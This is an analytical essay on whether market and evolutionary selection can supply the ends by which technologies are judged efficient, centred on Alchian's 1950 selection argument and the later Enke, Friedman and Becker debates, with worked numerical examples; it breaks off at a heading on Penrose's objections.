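# Market and evolutionary selection as a source of ends for technology

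## Why "the most efficient method" needs an end, and how selection might supply one

In a selection process, some variants in a population spread while others shrink or vanish because of how they differ. Natural selection among organisms is the familiar example. Economists have long described competition among firms as a similar process, in which firms with worse methods lose money and close, and the remaining firms' methods come to fill the industry. The economist Armen Alchian gave the classic account of this idea for markets in 1950. Since 2023, several writers have extended it to AI systems, and others have disputed the extension.

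People constantly rank methods by their efficiency, and such a ranking needs an end, meaning the valued result that a method is for. Ordinarily somebody picks the end. But if selection works as its theorists describe, perhaps nobody has to, because whatever property decides which methods last would serve as the standard, whether or not anyone cared about it.

### Efficiency as a ratio of values

In engineering, efficiency has an exact form. Alexander (2009), who traces the history of the concept, describes it as a ratio of the yield a process achieves to the resources it uses. Everyday talk is looser: people call an administrator efficient when they mean that the work gets done with ease, speed and good sense. For a method with several outputs (amounts y) and several inputs (amounts x), the exact version is

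efficiency = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …) / (p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …)

where each w is the value of one unit of an output and each p is the value of one unit of an input. Measurement supplies the x's and y's. It does not supply the weights.

An engineer can't compare the efficiency of machines without giving some outputs more weight than others, as Paul Heyne explains in an article on efficiency for Econlib, an online economics library. Energy is conserved, so if every unit of energy leaving a machine counted equally, output would always equal input and every machine would have an efficiency of exactly one. An engineer who rates one motor above another has already decided to count the useful work and ignore the heat. Heyne concludes that the phrase "technical efficiency" is meaningless, which goes too far, because once the engineer has decided which output counts, the measurement is as objective as any other.

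The economist Frank Knight made the parallel point about goods in 1923. He argued that where there is more than one kind of good, nobody can say what "more goods" means without measuring them in units of value. He was responding to the idea, which he traced to Thorstein Veblen, that society should take industry away from financiers and give it to technicians, who would produce more goods rather than more value. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021) reprints the passage.

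The weights don't matter when method A yields at least as much of every output as method B and uses no more of any input, because A then does at least as well on any positive weights. Real choices are seldom like that, and even when they are, somebody has to decide which outputs to count.

Which traffic light is most efficient depends on which outputs count. Many American cities replaced the incandescent bulbs in their signals with LEDs, which use 90 percent less energy and last far longer, according to Digital Trends' *LED Traffic Lights Don't Melt Snow*. If the end is a lit signal for the least electricity, the LED is better. But the old bulbs gave off most of their energy as heat, which kept the lenses clear of snow. LED signals can crust over in a storm, a problem that Digital Trends links to dozens of accidents and at least one death. If the end is a signal that drivers can read during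 a snowstorm, the old bulb is better, and the heat that was waste in summer becomes a useful output.

LEDs turn about 70 percent of the electricity they consume into heat, according to the Transportation Pooled Fund, through which American highway agencies share research costs. The trouble is that the total is so small, because for every 100 units of energy the old bulb drew, the LED draws 10 and gives off about 7 as heat.

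The Pooled Fund also puts the cost of clearing the lenses by hand at $30.60 per signal light per year. Suppose the old bulb's electricity costs E dollars a year. The LED's electricity then costs 0.1E, or 0.1E + 30.60 with the clearing, so the LED is cheaper whenever E exceeds $34. This rough comparison leaves out the LED's longer life and the collisions, which someone would have to put a price on. The Utah Department of Transportation's *Innovating Winter Driving Safety with Signal Heat Tape* (2024) describes adding heat tape to the signals, which deliberately uses electricity to melt snow. That makes sense only to people who count a clear lens as one of the outputs.

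Efficiency also depends on whose values set the weights, and economists usually count the values of whoever is willing and able to pay. Heyne gives the example of a mountain in Pennsylvania where people used to shoot hawks. In the 1930s a small group of hawk enthusiasts bought it and made it a sanctuary. By the economist's measure, this made the sanctuary the most efficient use of the land, since nobody would pay more to use it for something else. Heyne defends the measure as broad and practical, and it probably is for choosing between a florist and a petrol station on a corner lot.

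Market selection looks much worse as a source of ends when some of the people affected cannot bid. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman stressed the efficiency of American slavery and set off a fierce dispute. Whatever the merits of their figures, a plantation could count as efficient only if the measure gave no weight to what the enslaved people wanted.

### Ellul's "one best way"

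Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, based his theory of modern society on efficiency without specifying what end it should serve. *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964, is about what he called technique, the whole body of methods, from machinery to administration, that people judge only by their efficiency. Ellul held that in every field the most efficient method displaces all the others, and that people adopt this "one best way" without any real choice. The philosopher Wha-Chul Son restates this position in *Are We Still Pursuing Efficiency?*: once a calculation shows that a machine can produce more than some other method, all else being equal, people have no authority to choose the other method.

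Ellul describes people as selecting the means "best adapted to the desired end", so his account begins with an end. Elsewhere in the book, however, he writes that technical progress is governed only by "its own calculus of efficiency" and describes a complete separation of the goal from the mechanism. Without an end, that calculus has no weights for comparing methods, so it cannot rank them.

Son treats this as the foremost criticism of Ellul and cites a supporting case from the history of technology, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's account of the bicycle. They argue that the early design with a huge front wheel lost out because the social group that cared about safety prevailed over the group that cared about speed, and that efficiency did not decide the outcome. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg concludes more generally that "efficiency does not explain success; success explains efficiency,"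 meaning that people call a method efficient after it has won.

Son's defence of Ellul accepts most of this. He reads Ellul as saying that people justify technical development in the name of efficiency but seldom calculate it. Anyone can make a method look efficient by changing what the calculation includes, so a nuclear power plant and a regional solar system can both be called efficient. Langdon Winner uses the term "reverse adaptation" for the related habit of adjusting ends to fit the means already available. Son concludes that modern technological development has no *telos*, or final goal, because the goal has become redundant.

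This preserves Ellul's account of how people talk, but if anyone can describe any method as efficient, then efficiency cannot explain why one method and not another ended up everywhere, which Ellul plainly wanted to explain. In a passage on economic systems, which Son quotes, he writes that efficiency and success give history its direction, and that no person in any real sense makes the decision. He insists that what matters is which system is most efficient at the present moment, not that liberal capitalism was extraordinarily efficient a century earlier. Without the word "efficiency", this is close to a claim about selection, that what succeeds under current conditions stays without anyone having to want it. Ellul did not supply a mechanism that would make the claim true.

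### The mechanism

In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour. Different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations, so fitness is heritable. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, but proposes new formulations.

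*Grades of Organization and the Units of Selection Controversy* explains why each condition is needed. Selection needs alternatives to act on. The differences among them must affect reproductive success, or no type gains on another, and the advantage must pass to the next generation. The conditions don't refer to genes or even organisms. Lewontin applied them to every level of biological organization, and their generality also lets economists apply them to firms.

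The 1970 version of Lewontin's conditions requires only that offspring resemble their parents in success. His 1985 version, quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, requires that they resemble their parents in their traits, and it presents the three conditions as necessary as well as sufficient. The difference matters for firms because a company might stay profitable for thirty years by owning a good harbour, while its managers replace its methods every spring. Its success would persist, but no method would spread. An argument about methods therefore needs the 1985 version, in which the trait itself carries over.

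In markets, variation comes from firms doing the same job in different ways. Profitable firms expand and others contract, so differences in growth stand in for differences in the number of offspring. Heredity is the loosest fit, because methods can pass between unrelated firms. A firm keeps its routines as experienced staff train new staff, but rivals also copy what seems to work. *Innovation Is Not One Thing*, an article in the newsletter From Poverty to Progress, summarizes the evolutionary economics of Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter along these lines, with firms experimenting, markets selecting and successful innovations spreading.

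A simple example shows how the parts work together. Suppose half of an industry's sales come from firms using method A, which grow by 10 percent a year, and half from firms using method B, which grow by 5 percent. After fifty years the A firms outsell the B firms by (1.10/1.05)⁵⁰, or about ten to one, and hold about 91 percent of the market. If there is no heredity, and every firm instead tosses a coin each January to choose its method for the year, A's share rises from 50 to about 51 percent by December and falls back in January, every year. If both groups grow at the same rate, the shares never change. In the first version, A takes over although nobody in the industry has compared the two methods or even noticed that there are two.

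### The argument in five steps

That last feature makes selection look like an answer to Ellul's missing end. The steps of the argument follow, each with the most direct way it could fail.

1. Variation: methods, firms or agents differ. The step fails where everyone does the job in the same way, for instance because a regulation or a single supplier dictates the method.
2. Retention: the differences last or spread by copying. The step fails where firms change their methods faster than competition can shift sales between them, or where rivals cannot work out what to copy.
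3. Selection: competition shrinks those that do worse by some criterion. The step fails where subsidy or monopoly shelters the losers, or where luck swamps the differences between methods.
4. Independence: the criterion works whatever the participants want. The step fails where people can change the criterion itself, as legislators do when they tax a method or as rivals do when they agree not to compete on some point.
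5. Conclusion: the criterion is therefore the end relative to which the surviving methods are efficient. The step fails if a property can decide what survives without being what anything is for.

The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions in a different order, and whether they hold is a factual question whose answer may vary by industry. The fourth is also factual but harder to settle, because participants who are powerless individually may have considerable power together. The fifth is a philosophical claim, which someone could reject while accepting the other four. Heyne's example of urban commuting gives a reason for caution. Drivers pay nothing for the air and streets they use, and together they produce congestion and pollution that none of them wants. It would be odd to call smog the end of commuting just because it arises regardless of drivers' wishes. The parallel is imperfect,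 since smog is a by-product and not a selection criterion, but it shows that something can be independent of anyone's wishes without being an end. A selection criterion also differs from an aim, which somebody pursues, and from a function, which explains why a trait was kept.

Feenberg's reversal points to another danger in the third step. If "efficient" means only "still here", then it is true by definition that efficient methods survive, which explains nothing, and the end that selection was supposed to provide is just survival. To avoid this circularity, a defender has to name the criterion before looking at who survived, and observers must be able to measure it in firms that are about to fail as well as in firms that are about to grow. Alchian's candidate was the profit a firm actually makes, whatever its managers intended.

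## Alchian's argument that markets select by realized profit

In the 1940s economists were arguing about whether businessmen think the way economic theory assumes. Under the standard theory, marginal analysis, a firm maximizes profit by expanding until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, and it hires workers on the same principle. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch had reported that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs. In 1946 Richard Lester argued that the theory was wrong because businessmen don't make its calculations, and Fritz Machlup defended it by arguing that they do. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois 2008) traces this history and quotes Armen Alchian's 1982 verdict that both positions were irrelevant.

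*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argues that an economist who knows what makes money can predict which kinds of firm will last without knowing what anyone is thinking. Alchian first discards profit maximization as a guide to action, then imagines an economy in which everyone acts at random, and finally adds human purposes back in.

### Why "maximize profit" is not an instruction

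Alchian started from the economist Gerhard Tintner's claim that profit maximization makes no sense under uncertainty. People can't foresee the future, and they can't solve problems with many variables even when a best answer exists. Each action a firm could take therefore has a range of possible outcomes, only one of which will happen, and the ranges for different actions overlap.

Suppose a firm can renew a supply contract, which will bring a profit of $40,000 or $60,000 with equal probability. Or it can use the same staff to launch a new product, which will either lose $100,000 or make $260,000, again with equal probability. The launch has a higher average profit, $80,000 against $50,000, but a much wider spread. It will make more than renewing only if the product sells. The manager can't know in advance whether it will, so can't choose between the two by aiming to maximize profit.

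People can still prefer one spread to another. An owner with $50,000 in the bank might sensibly take the contract, while a conglomerate with forty such launches under way might sensibly take the launch. Alchian objected that choosing the action with the highest average "completely begs the question of uncertainty", because it ignores the spread. That is a fair complaint about whether the rule is wise, but the rule is not meaningless, since anyone who knows the probabilities can follow it. His narrower claim, that no rule available beforehand will pick the action that turns out to earn the most when the spreads overlap, holds up better. If the launch could never make less than $70,000, the spreads would not overlap, and the launch would beat the contract every time.

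### Results instead of motives

Alchian replaces maximization with market selection after the fact. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability," he wrote. Firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whether their results came from reasoning or accident.

Suppose a hundred firms face the choice above, each with $50,000 in reserve, and half renew while half launch. A year later, about twenty-five of the launchers have failed, while every firm that renewed is still in business. But the twenty-five most profitable firms are all launchers, so a journalist who studies only those firms will conclude that boldness is profitable. Alchian thought that greater uncertainty made it more likely that profits would go to "venturesome and lucky" people rather than to logical and careful ones.

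He also compared the market to a race, in which the prize goes to the fastest even if none of the runners tries hard. Say three bakeries bake the same loaf for $2.00, $2.20 and $2.40. At a price of $2.50, all of them make money and stay in business. If the bakery with the lowest costs expands and pushes the price down to $2.30, the one with the highest costs loses ten cents a loaf and eventually closes. A better oven might cut the cost to $1.50 a loaf, but if nobody has built one, it doesn't threaten the $2.00 bakery.

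Alchian did not distinguish making a profit from doing better than one's rivals. The two usually coincide because rivals affect a firm through the price, but the worst bakery makes money in a boom, and the best may not make any in a bad slump. Either standard tests only methods that somebody has tried. An observer can therefore learn from realized profit that the $2.00 method beats the $2.40 one, but not that it is Ellul's "one best way".

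### Adoption and adaptation

To show how much selection can do without help from the participants, Alchian temporarily removed all foresight and motivation from his model. He started with plants that "grow" to the sunny side of a building. Leaves that happen to get more light grow faster, so the plant seems to have chosen the sunny side even though it doesn't want the sun.

In his main example, thousands of people set out from Chicago by car, each choosing a road at random, and only one road has petrol stations. The travellers on that road keep going, and the others soon stop. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict where the traffic will be, even though none of the drivers knows this. The drivers who got through were lucky, though onlookers might call them wise or efficient. If the petrol companies then move their supplies to another road, some of the stranded drivers can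 start again, the formerly successful ones run out of petrol, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed course.

Alchian distinguished a firm that adapts, by changing itself to suit its conditions, from one that the environment "adopts" because conditions happen to suit it as it is. Both processes can leave an industry full of well-suited firms, so an observer who sees only the survivors can't tell whether any of them changed. Alchian warned against assuming that they did, which he called "economic Lysenkoism" after the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who held that organisms pass on changes that their surroundings have produced in them.

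The example makes selection look easier than it is in one respect, because stranded drivers wait at the roadside until the petrol arrives, whereas bankrupt firms generally don't. After the first round of closures, an industry can respond to a second change only if the surviving firms still vary or different firms enter. Alchian himself required that the drivers be varied and willing to take risks.

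He also wrote that "the correct direction of travel will be established", where "correct" can only mean the direction with petrol. If only the road to Milwaukee has petrol, a driver who hoped to reach Denver will end up in Milwaukee. The story strongly supports the claim that a selection criterion can work whatever the participants want. For the same reason, it gives no grounds for thinking that Milwaukee was the purpose of the trip, or that it would still have been the purpose if someone had put the petrol on another road. Lawmakers can similarly change which firms survive by changing a tax.

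### Luck as an explanation of survival

Firms that last for generations, and families that stay rich for as long, may owe their success to chance rather than foresight. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off to match coins, tossing once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is level with the other again. Alchian reports that after ten years, about a hundred of the million pairs would still be playing.

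The chance that a pair has never been level during 2n tosses equals the chance that it is exactly level at toss 2n. This surprising fact follows from the reflection principle, which counts paths by pairing each one with its mirror image, and *A Summary of the Simple Symmetric Random Walk on the Line* (2023) sets out the steps. Of the 2²ⁿ possible sequences of tosses, the level ones are those in which each player wins exactly n times, so

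P(not yet level after 2n tosses) = C(2n, n) / 2²ⁿ ≈ 1/√(πn)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n tosses out of 2n. After two tosses the chance is 1/2, after four it is 3/8, and after a hundred it is about 8 percent. The approximation on the right is already very close by then.

Eight hours of tossing is 28,800 tosses a day, or about 105 million in ten years, so n is about 52.6 million and √(πn) is about 12,850. Dividing a million pairs by 12,850 leaves about 80 still playing. A thousand years is a hundred times as long, but the number still playing falls only tenfold, to about 8, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses. Alchian's figures, "about a hundred-odd pairs" and "a dozen or so", are somewhat high, though this doesn't affect his point. If each round needs two tosses, one by each player, there are half as many rounds and the answers are 110 and 11,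 which may be what he or Borel had in mind.

If a few in a million games of pure chance can last a thousand years, the age of a business doesn't by itself show that anyone ran it well. Alchian held that one can't infer anything from age without knowing how many firms started and the size, risk and frequency of their bets. He added that the real world might even contain fewer old firms than chance would produce.

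The same formula has a consequence that Alchian did not draw. A new pair has about an 80 in a million chance of lasting ten years. A pair that has already lasted a hundred years has a chance of √(100/110), or about 95 percent, of lasting another ten. The coin is still fair, but after so long a pair is usually far from level and needs a long run of luck to get back. So if old firms fail less often than young ones, pure chance would produce this too, provided that past winnings cushion later losses.

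In a long game of fair coin tosses, the lead changes hands less often than one might expect, and one player is usually ahead for most of the game. By the arcsine law, one player leads for more than nine-tenths of the time in about 41 percent of long games, while the split falls between 40–60 and 60–40 in only about 13 percent. Someone who watched a lopsided game without knowing that a coin decided it would probably start looking for the secret of the winner's success.

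This shows that a list of long-lived firms isn't enough to tell skill from luck without a count of the firms that failed. It doesn't show that real firms survive by luck, and Alchian said that he did not mean to base all analysis on models dominated by chance.

### A wage rise to which no firm responds

Alchian used an example about wages to illustrate that chance in the behaviour of firms is compatible with order in the industry. Suppose that wages rise and businessmen all tell a researcher that they did not adjust their workforce in response. Lester would have counted this against marginal analysis, which predicts that firms use less labour when it costs more.

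Suppose fifty firms each use 10 workers and 2 machines, and fifty others make the same output with 4 workers and 8 machines. A worker and a machine each cost $100 a day, so every firm spends $1,200 a day, and each takes in $1,250. Then the daily wage rises to $120, which raises costs to $1,400 for the labour-heavy firms and $1,280 for the machine-heavy ones. If prices rise enough for each firm to take in $1,300, the labour-heavy firms lose $100 a day and the machine-heavy ones still make $20. When half of the labour-heavy firms have closed, the average firm in the industry employs 6 workers, down from 7. When all of them have closed, the average is 4. Average employment falls after the wage rise, as the theory predicts, even though every businessman truthfully told the researcher that his firm had not changed its methods.

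The prediction is about the set of firms, and Alchian said explicitly that no single firm need change. He therefore thought that the kind of questionnaires economists had been using could not test marginal analysis. This goes a little far, because a questionnaire could show that all the firms in an industry use the same mix of workers and machines, in which case closures would not change the average mix.

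Alchian was more careful about how much an economist can predict. An economist's confidence about the effect of a wage rise should depend on how close the industry was to the best arrangement beforehand. If the industry was still moving towards machines for an earlier reason, the change after the wage rise has two causes, and an economist who attributes all of it to wages will overstate their effect.

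### Imitation, and a grasshopper on a heap of rocks

After showing what chance can do, Alchian brought purpose back into his argument. People do try to make profits, but they have so little foresight that they mostly rely on two kinds of behaviour.

One mechanism Alchian described is imitation, in which managers copy what successful firms have in common. He explained conventional mark-ups, "orthodox" accounting ratios and the habit of following a rival's prices as rules drawn from observed success. Copying also spares managers from making decisions that others might later blame them for. It even produces novelty, since people who copy badly sometimes hit on something better, which others then copy. Alchian noted that people who deliberately depart from the rules "become" innovators if they succeed and "become" reckless if they fail.

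Alchian wrote that imitation, innovation and positive profits are the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. Heredity is again the weakest of the three analogies, and Levallois notes that critics starting with Edith Penrose in 1952 have objected that Alchian never identified a counterpart to genes. The Borel example adds to the difficulty, because when much of success is due to luck, managers who copy successful firms will copy many habits that had nothing to do with their success.

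The other kind of behaviour is trial and error, which economists had used to argue that firms would reach maximum profit step by step. Alchian replied by comparing the firm to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can crawl to the top of its own rock, but it can't see far enough to know that reaching the top of the mound might first require going down or hopping to another rock. Similarly, a firm might earn yearly profits of $10,000, $14,000, $12,000, $15,000 and $20,000 from running one, two, three, four and five delivery vans. If it adds one van at a time and goes back whenever profit falls, it will stop at two.

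Trial and error is harder when conditions change. If customers and prices are different by the time a firm tries a second action, comparing its result with the first is worthless, and the firm learns only whether its result was tolerable. "Trial and error becomes survival or death," Alchian wrote. He concluded that the economic system discovers success through a "blanketing shotgun process", in which many firms try many things, and that individual firms do not converge on it. This is probably too pessimistic for decisions that a firm can repeat cheaply and often, such as the price of a sandwich, but much more plausible for decisions such as where to build a factory.

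### What Alchian did not claim

Alchian rejected three stronger readings of his argument: that people act without purpose, that the winners are good by any absolute standard, and that survivors maximize profits. On purpose, he wrote that the random model was only a way of isolating one element. On profits, he wrote that the economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms will converge on the action that perfect foresight would have chosen, because success comes from the actions people actually try, "not from some set of perfect actions".

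Reference works still credit him with the last of these. David Henderson, in Econlib's *Armen A. Alchian*, says he argued that the firms we observe "will have maximized profits". HET Website's *Armen A. Alchian* says he held that in the long run "only profit-maximizers will survive". Truth on the Market's *'Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory,' by Armen Alchian* is more careful about what firms can calculate, but still says that competition produces profit-maximizing outcomes. It also quotes, as a famous remark of Alchian's, a sentence that is not in the 1950 paper. In that sentence, imitation and innovation are the counterparts of natural selection, and profit, his actual selection criterion, is missing.

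Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, wrote that Alchian "carefully and clearly rejected" the view that natural selection produces profit-maximizing firms. He blamed the confusion on economists who relied on Milton Friedman's reading of Alchian. Friedman had cited Alchian's paper in support of his own, stronger claim. Rosolino Candela, writing for Econlib, traces the label "Alchian thesis" to the economist Mark Blaug in 1980. Candela adds that the thesis becomes circular if "maximum profit" means whatever profit the survivors made.

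Historians disagree about how far Friedman departed from Alchian. Kay sees a greater departure than Levallois does, and Alchian's text better supports Kay. Levallois reads Alchian as expecting industries to end up populated by maximizing firms, and the text gives him some support. Alchian wrote that survival conditions "may push" the surviving firms towards an optimum that nobody can know. In a footnote he allowed readers to take his argument as a reason why models based on certainty might predict well, and then reminded them of the dangers. But saying that firms may be pushed towards an optimum is a much weaker claim than saying that they will have maximized.

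Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, grant that firms cannot be rational maximizers but treat the persistence of seemingly wasteful features, such as bureaucracy and conservatism, as a strong argument that these features help firms. On Alchian's argument, a feature's persistence shows only that no rival without it has done enough better to drive out the firms that have it. The feature might be useful, it might be harmless, or all the competing firms might be inefficient in the same way.

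### Bombers and the search for a criterion

Levallois attributes much of the argument to Alchian's work at RAND, a California research organization funded largely by the Air Force. In the late 1940s Alchian studied the production of twenty-two types of wartime aircraft. Engineers used a curve to predict the labour that each successive plane would need, and Alchian found that for a run of a thousand planes the predictions were off by 25 percent on average. If the forecast costs of two designs differ by 10 percent, a planner can't tell from such a curve which will be cheaper. He concluded that a planner can choose reliably only between alternatives that differ by more than the error in the forecast. This is another form of the problem of overlapping spreads.

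RAND's economists also had trouble choosing an end. In early 1950 RAND gave the Air Force a study that compared some 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers. According to *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, the analysts scored the options by damage inflicted per dollar, per pound of aircraft lost and per aircrew lost. The best bomber weighed about 107,000 pounds on either of the first two ratios and about 170,000 on the third. The Air Force rejected the recommendation, and its critics of the study, nearly all former aircrew, were angry at how little weight it gave to the lives of crews. The economists called this the "criteria problem", and Alchian took part in their unsuccessful search for a universal yardstick.

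Levallois presents both episodes as sources of the 1950 paper. The dates fit the aircraft study better, since Alchian had finished it by 1949. He was already writing to Friedman about a revised version of the paper in November 1949, before the Air Force had seen the bombing study. The bombing study's failure therefore can't have prompted the paper, although the arguments while RAND was preparing the study may have helped.

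Alchian gave a different account. He said that the idea came to him while he was teaching Lester and Machlup's articles, and that he thought it too obvious to publish until his colleague Stephen Enke pressed him. Daniel Benjamin, introducing Alchian's *Choice and Cost under Uncertainty* (2006), adds that he also needed encouragement from Friedman. In 1953 Alchian said that the theory did not depend on biology, and that he had added the comparison because readers of an early draft found it helpful. Levallois thinks that the reasoning owes at least as much to statistical mechanics as to biology. Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that derives the steady pressure of a gas from the erratic motion of its molecules.

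A baker doesn't need to decide which ratio measures a good bakery, because customers' money and the bakery's costs determine whether it stays open. An air force has no such test short of a war, so Alchian advised the military to create the variety on purpose. *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis* (Alchian and Kessel, 1954) warned that studies like the bomber one might do more harm than good as RAND's clients were then using them. In a passage reprinted in *B-52 Development and Defense Lessons from Armen Alchian* (2018), a post on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, Alchian recommended developing a range of alternative weapons, knowing that critics would later be able to show that most of them had been "useless".

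## Whether survival leads to profit maximization

Alchian thought that survival required only positive profits, not maximum ones. Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that under strong competition, only firms with the best possible policies survive in the end. Milton Friedman popularized a similar claim in 1953. If Enke and Friedman were right, selection would not only remove bad methods but also lead to what Ellul called the one best way, at least where the end is profit.

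### Enke's long run

Enke agreed with Alchian that it is unreasonable to suppose that every firm acts to maximize profits, and that economists therefore can't predict what a single firm will do in the short run. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote his argument that in the long run, where firms actively compete, natural selection will tend to leave only those that "through good luck or great skill have managed, almost or completely, to optimize". These firms earn normal profits, a return just high enough to keep the owners' money in the business. Economists can then make predictions about the whole industry as if every firm knew how to maximize profits.

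The argument is that competition raises the standard for survival until only the most profitable firms meet it. Suppose three bakeries make the same loaf for $2.00, $2.20 and $2.40. If the cheapest keeps expanding, the price falls to $2.00 and the other two close. At that price a bakery can break even only by doing as well as the best one, so any bakery that makes a positive profit (counting normal profit as positive) also makes the highest profit.

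Enke's argument adds to Alchian's, but the best bakery is still only the best one in town. The argument also requires the $2.00 baker to keep expanding while flour prices and customers' tastes stay stable. Enke did not work out how much expansion or stability it requires. Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, points out that Alchian, Enke and Friedman all lacked an explicit model of the selection process.

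### Friedman's billiard player

In his essay on how to judge economic theories, Friedman thought one could make excellent predictions of an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player knew the formulas for the best directions of travel, judged every angle exactly and calculated instantly. The player does none of this, but would not be an expert without some other way of reaching nearly the same result.

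Friedman argued that firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their goods and expanded each activity until one more unit would add as much to cost as to revenue. A businessman may say that he sets prices at average cost, and a billiard player asked how he chooses his shots may say that he just figures it out. Friedman thought that neither answer was a test of the theory, which should be judged by its predictions.

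Milton Friedman gave two reasons for confidence in the hypothesis that firms maximize returns. The first was selection. Whatever drives a firm's decisions, even habit or chance, the firm prospers when they happen to match what a maximizer would do. Otherwise it tends to lose resources and survives only if somebody outside puts more in. He considered the second reason more important: economists had applied the hypothesis countless times without contradicting it, though he conceded that this evidence was hard to document.

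Friedman also replaced profit with "expected returns" as what firms are supposed to maximize, since he accepted that nobody can maximize profit in advance under uncertainty. He meant the term to cover both the average amount of money and measures that allow for the owner's attitude to risk. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a cautious owner who renews a supply contract and a bold one who launches a product can both count as maximizers, even if only one of them is still in business a year later.

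The as-if theory fits the billiard player better than it fits most firms. He has taken thousands of similar shots and seen each result within seconds, so his accuracy comes from practice and has little to do with survival. Even so, an expert only has to be better than other players. If the champion makes 70 percent of difficult shots and his rivals make 60, the theory is wrong about three difficult shots in ten, because it predicts that he makes them all.

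Friedman's own standards favor a fuller theory. Like Alchian, he compared firms to leaves that seem to seek the sun. But he preferred the explanation that leaves grow where there is light, because it belongs to a theory that covers more cases. He also said that the important problem with a formula is specifying where it works. The formula for falling bodies, for example, works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof but badly for a feather. Friedman never specified which firms the assumption of profit maximization works for.

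### Becker's random shoppers

In 1962 Gary Becker showed that one central prediction of economics, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, requires neither maximizers nor selection. He argued that it would hold even if shoppers chose at random, because their money would run out sooner at a higher price.

Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, gives a version with numbers. Each shopper has $100 to spend on two goods, x and y, and picks at random among all the combinations that use up the $100. A unit of y always costs $1. A unit of x costs $2, so a shopper can afford at most 50 units of x. With many shoppers, the average purchase of x is half the maximum, or 25. In general, the average is income / (2 × price of x), so it rises to 50 if the price falls to $1 and drops to 12.5 if the price rises to $4.

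Individual shoppers don't always obey this law. Of the fourteen simulated shoppers Peck lists, four bought less x after its price fell from $2 to $1. This is close to the expected number, because each shopper is equally likely to buy any amount from 0 to 50 units before the change and any amount from 0 to 100 after it, which gives a one in four chance of buying less.

A price rise also makes people poorer, which could by itself lead them to buy less. Economists remove this effect by adjusting incomes so that people can still just afford what they bought before. The average shopper bought 25 x and 50 y, which together cost $150 when x costs $4 and $75 when x costs $1, so shoppers get those incomes instead of $100.

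| Price of x | Average x bought, income $100 | Adjusted income | Average x bought, adjusted income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 12.5 | $150 | 18.75 |
| $2 | 25 | $100 | 25 |
| $1 | 50 | $75 | 37.5 |

The adjustment weakens the response, but average purchases still fall as the price rises. The result depends on having many shoppers. In Peck's simulation, it held with fifty shoppers but not with ten.

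Becker assumed that shoppers were equally likely to choose any affordable combination, but Peck (2006) proves that the result holds for any distribution of random choices, as long as the share of income spent on a good does not depend on its price. If shoppers spend an average of 30 percent of their income on x, the average purchase is 0.3 × income / price, which falls as the price rises. People who buy a handbag because it is expensive would not meet this condition.

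Becker's other shoppers follow habit and keep buying what they bought before if they can. Suppose that the price of x rises from $2 to $4 and incomes rise to $150. Only the half of shoppers who were buying 25 units of x or fewer can still afford their old basket. A quarter of all shoppers had been buying more than 37.5 units, which is now the most that anyone can afford, so they have to cut back. Unless other shoppers happen to buy more, the average amount of x bought falls.

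Becker's argument about sellers is closer to selection. Shalizi (2018), in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)*, explains that more techniques and sizes of firm are profitable at a high price than at a low one. Firms can't make losses forever, so a fall in price drives some out and reduces supply, even if none of them maximizes profit.

Becker saw himself as defending standard economics, but his result removes some of the evidence for it. In a passage quoted by the blog Fresh Economic Thinking, he accepted that the main evidence that households behave "as if" they were rational equally supports the claim that they behave "as if" they were irrational. Friedman had said that theories should be judged by their predictions. If random choice and maximization both predict that demand falls when prices rise, observing such a fall can't favour maximization over random choice. Shalizi objects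 that "This assumption is superfluous, therefore it should be retained" is a strange rule of method.

Demand curves slope down even if people choose at random. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, use this result against the claim that markets produce the best outcome. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $5,000 for a car and the owner would accept as little as $4,000. If they trade at $4,500, each gains $500, but only if those figures reflect what the car is worth to them. If people choose at random, nothing guarantees that a given trade makes either side better off, so the market would be orderly but not efficient in the economist's sense.

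The argument is logically valid, but it doesn't show that people actually choose at random. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer say they offer no positive evidence against rationality. Someone with other evidence that buyers know what they want can keep the stronger conclusion.

The economist Israel Kirzner replied to Becker that somebody must still set the prices. Becker's shoppers respond to a price that has already changed, and Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, takes Kirzner's point to be that Becker had therefore not eliminated rationality. Kirzner thought that prices move towards the market-clearing level because people revise plans that fail. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer think that Becker's published answer never dealt with this, and they offer a better one from a 1993 experiment. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder had computer programs make random offers to buy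 and sell in an auction, subject to a budget constraint. After a few rounds, prices came close to those that human traders reached, near the level that theory predicts. The rules of an auction can therefore partly replace the purposeful revision of plans that Kirzner described. But most shops are not auctions, and a grocer who sets prices at random will have either shortages or spoiled fruit.

### Penrose's objections

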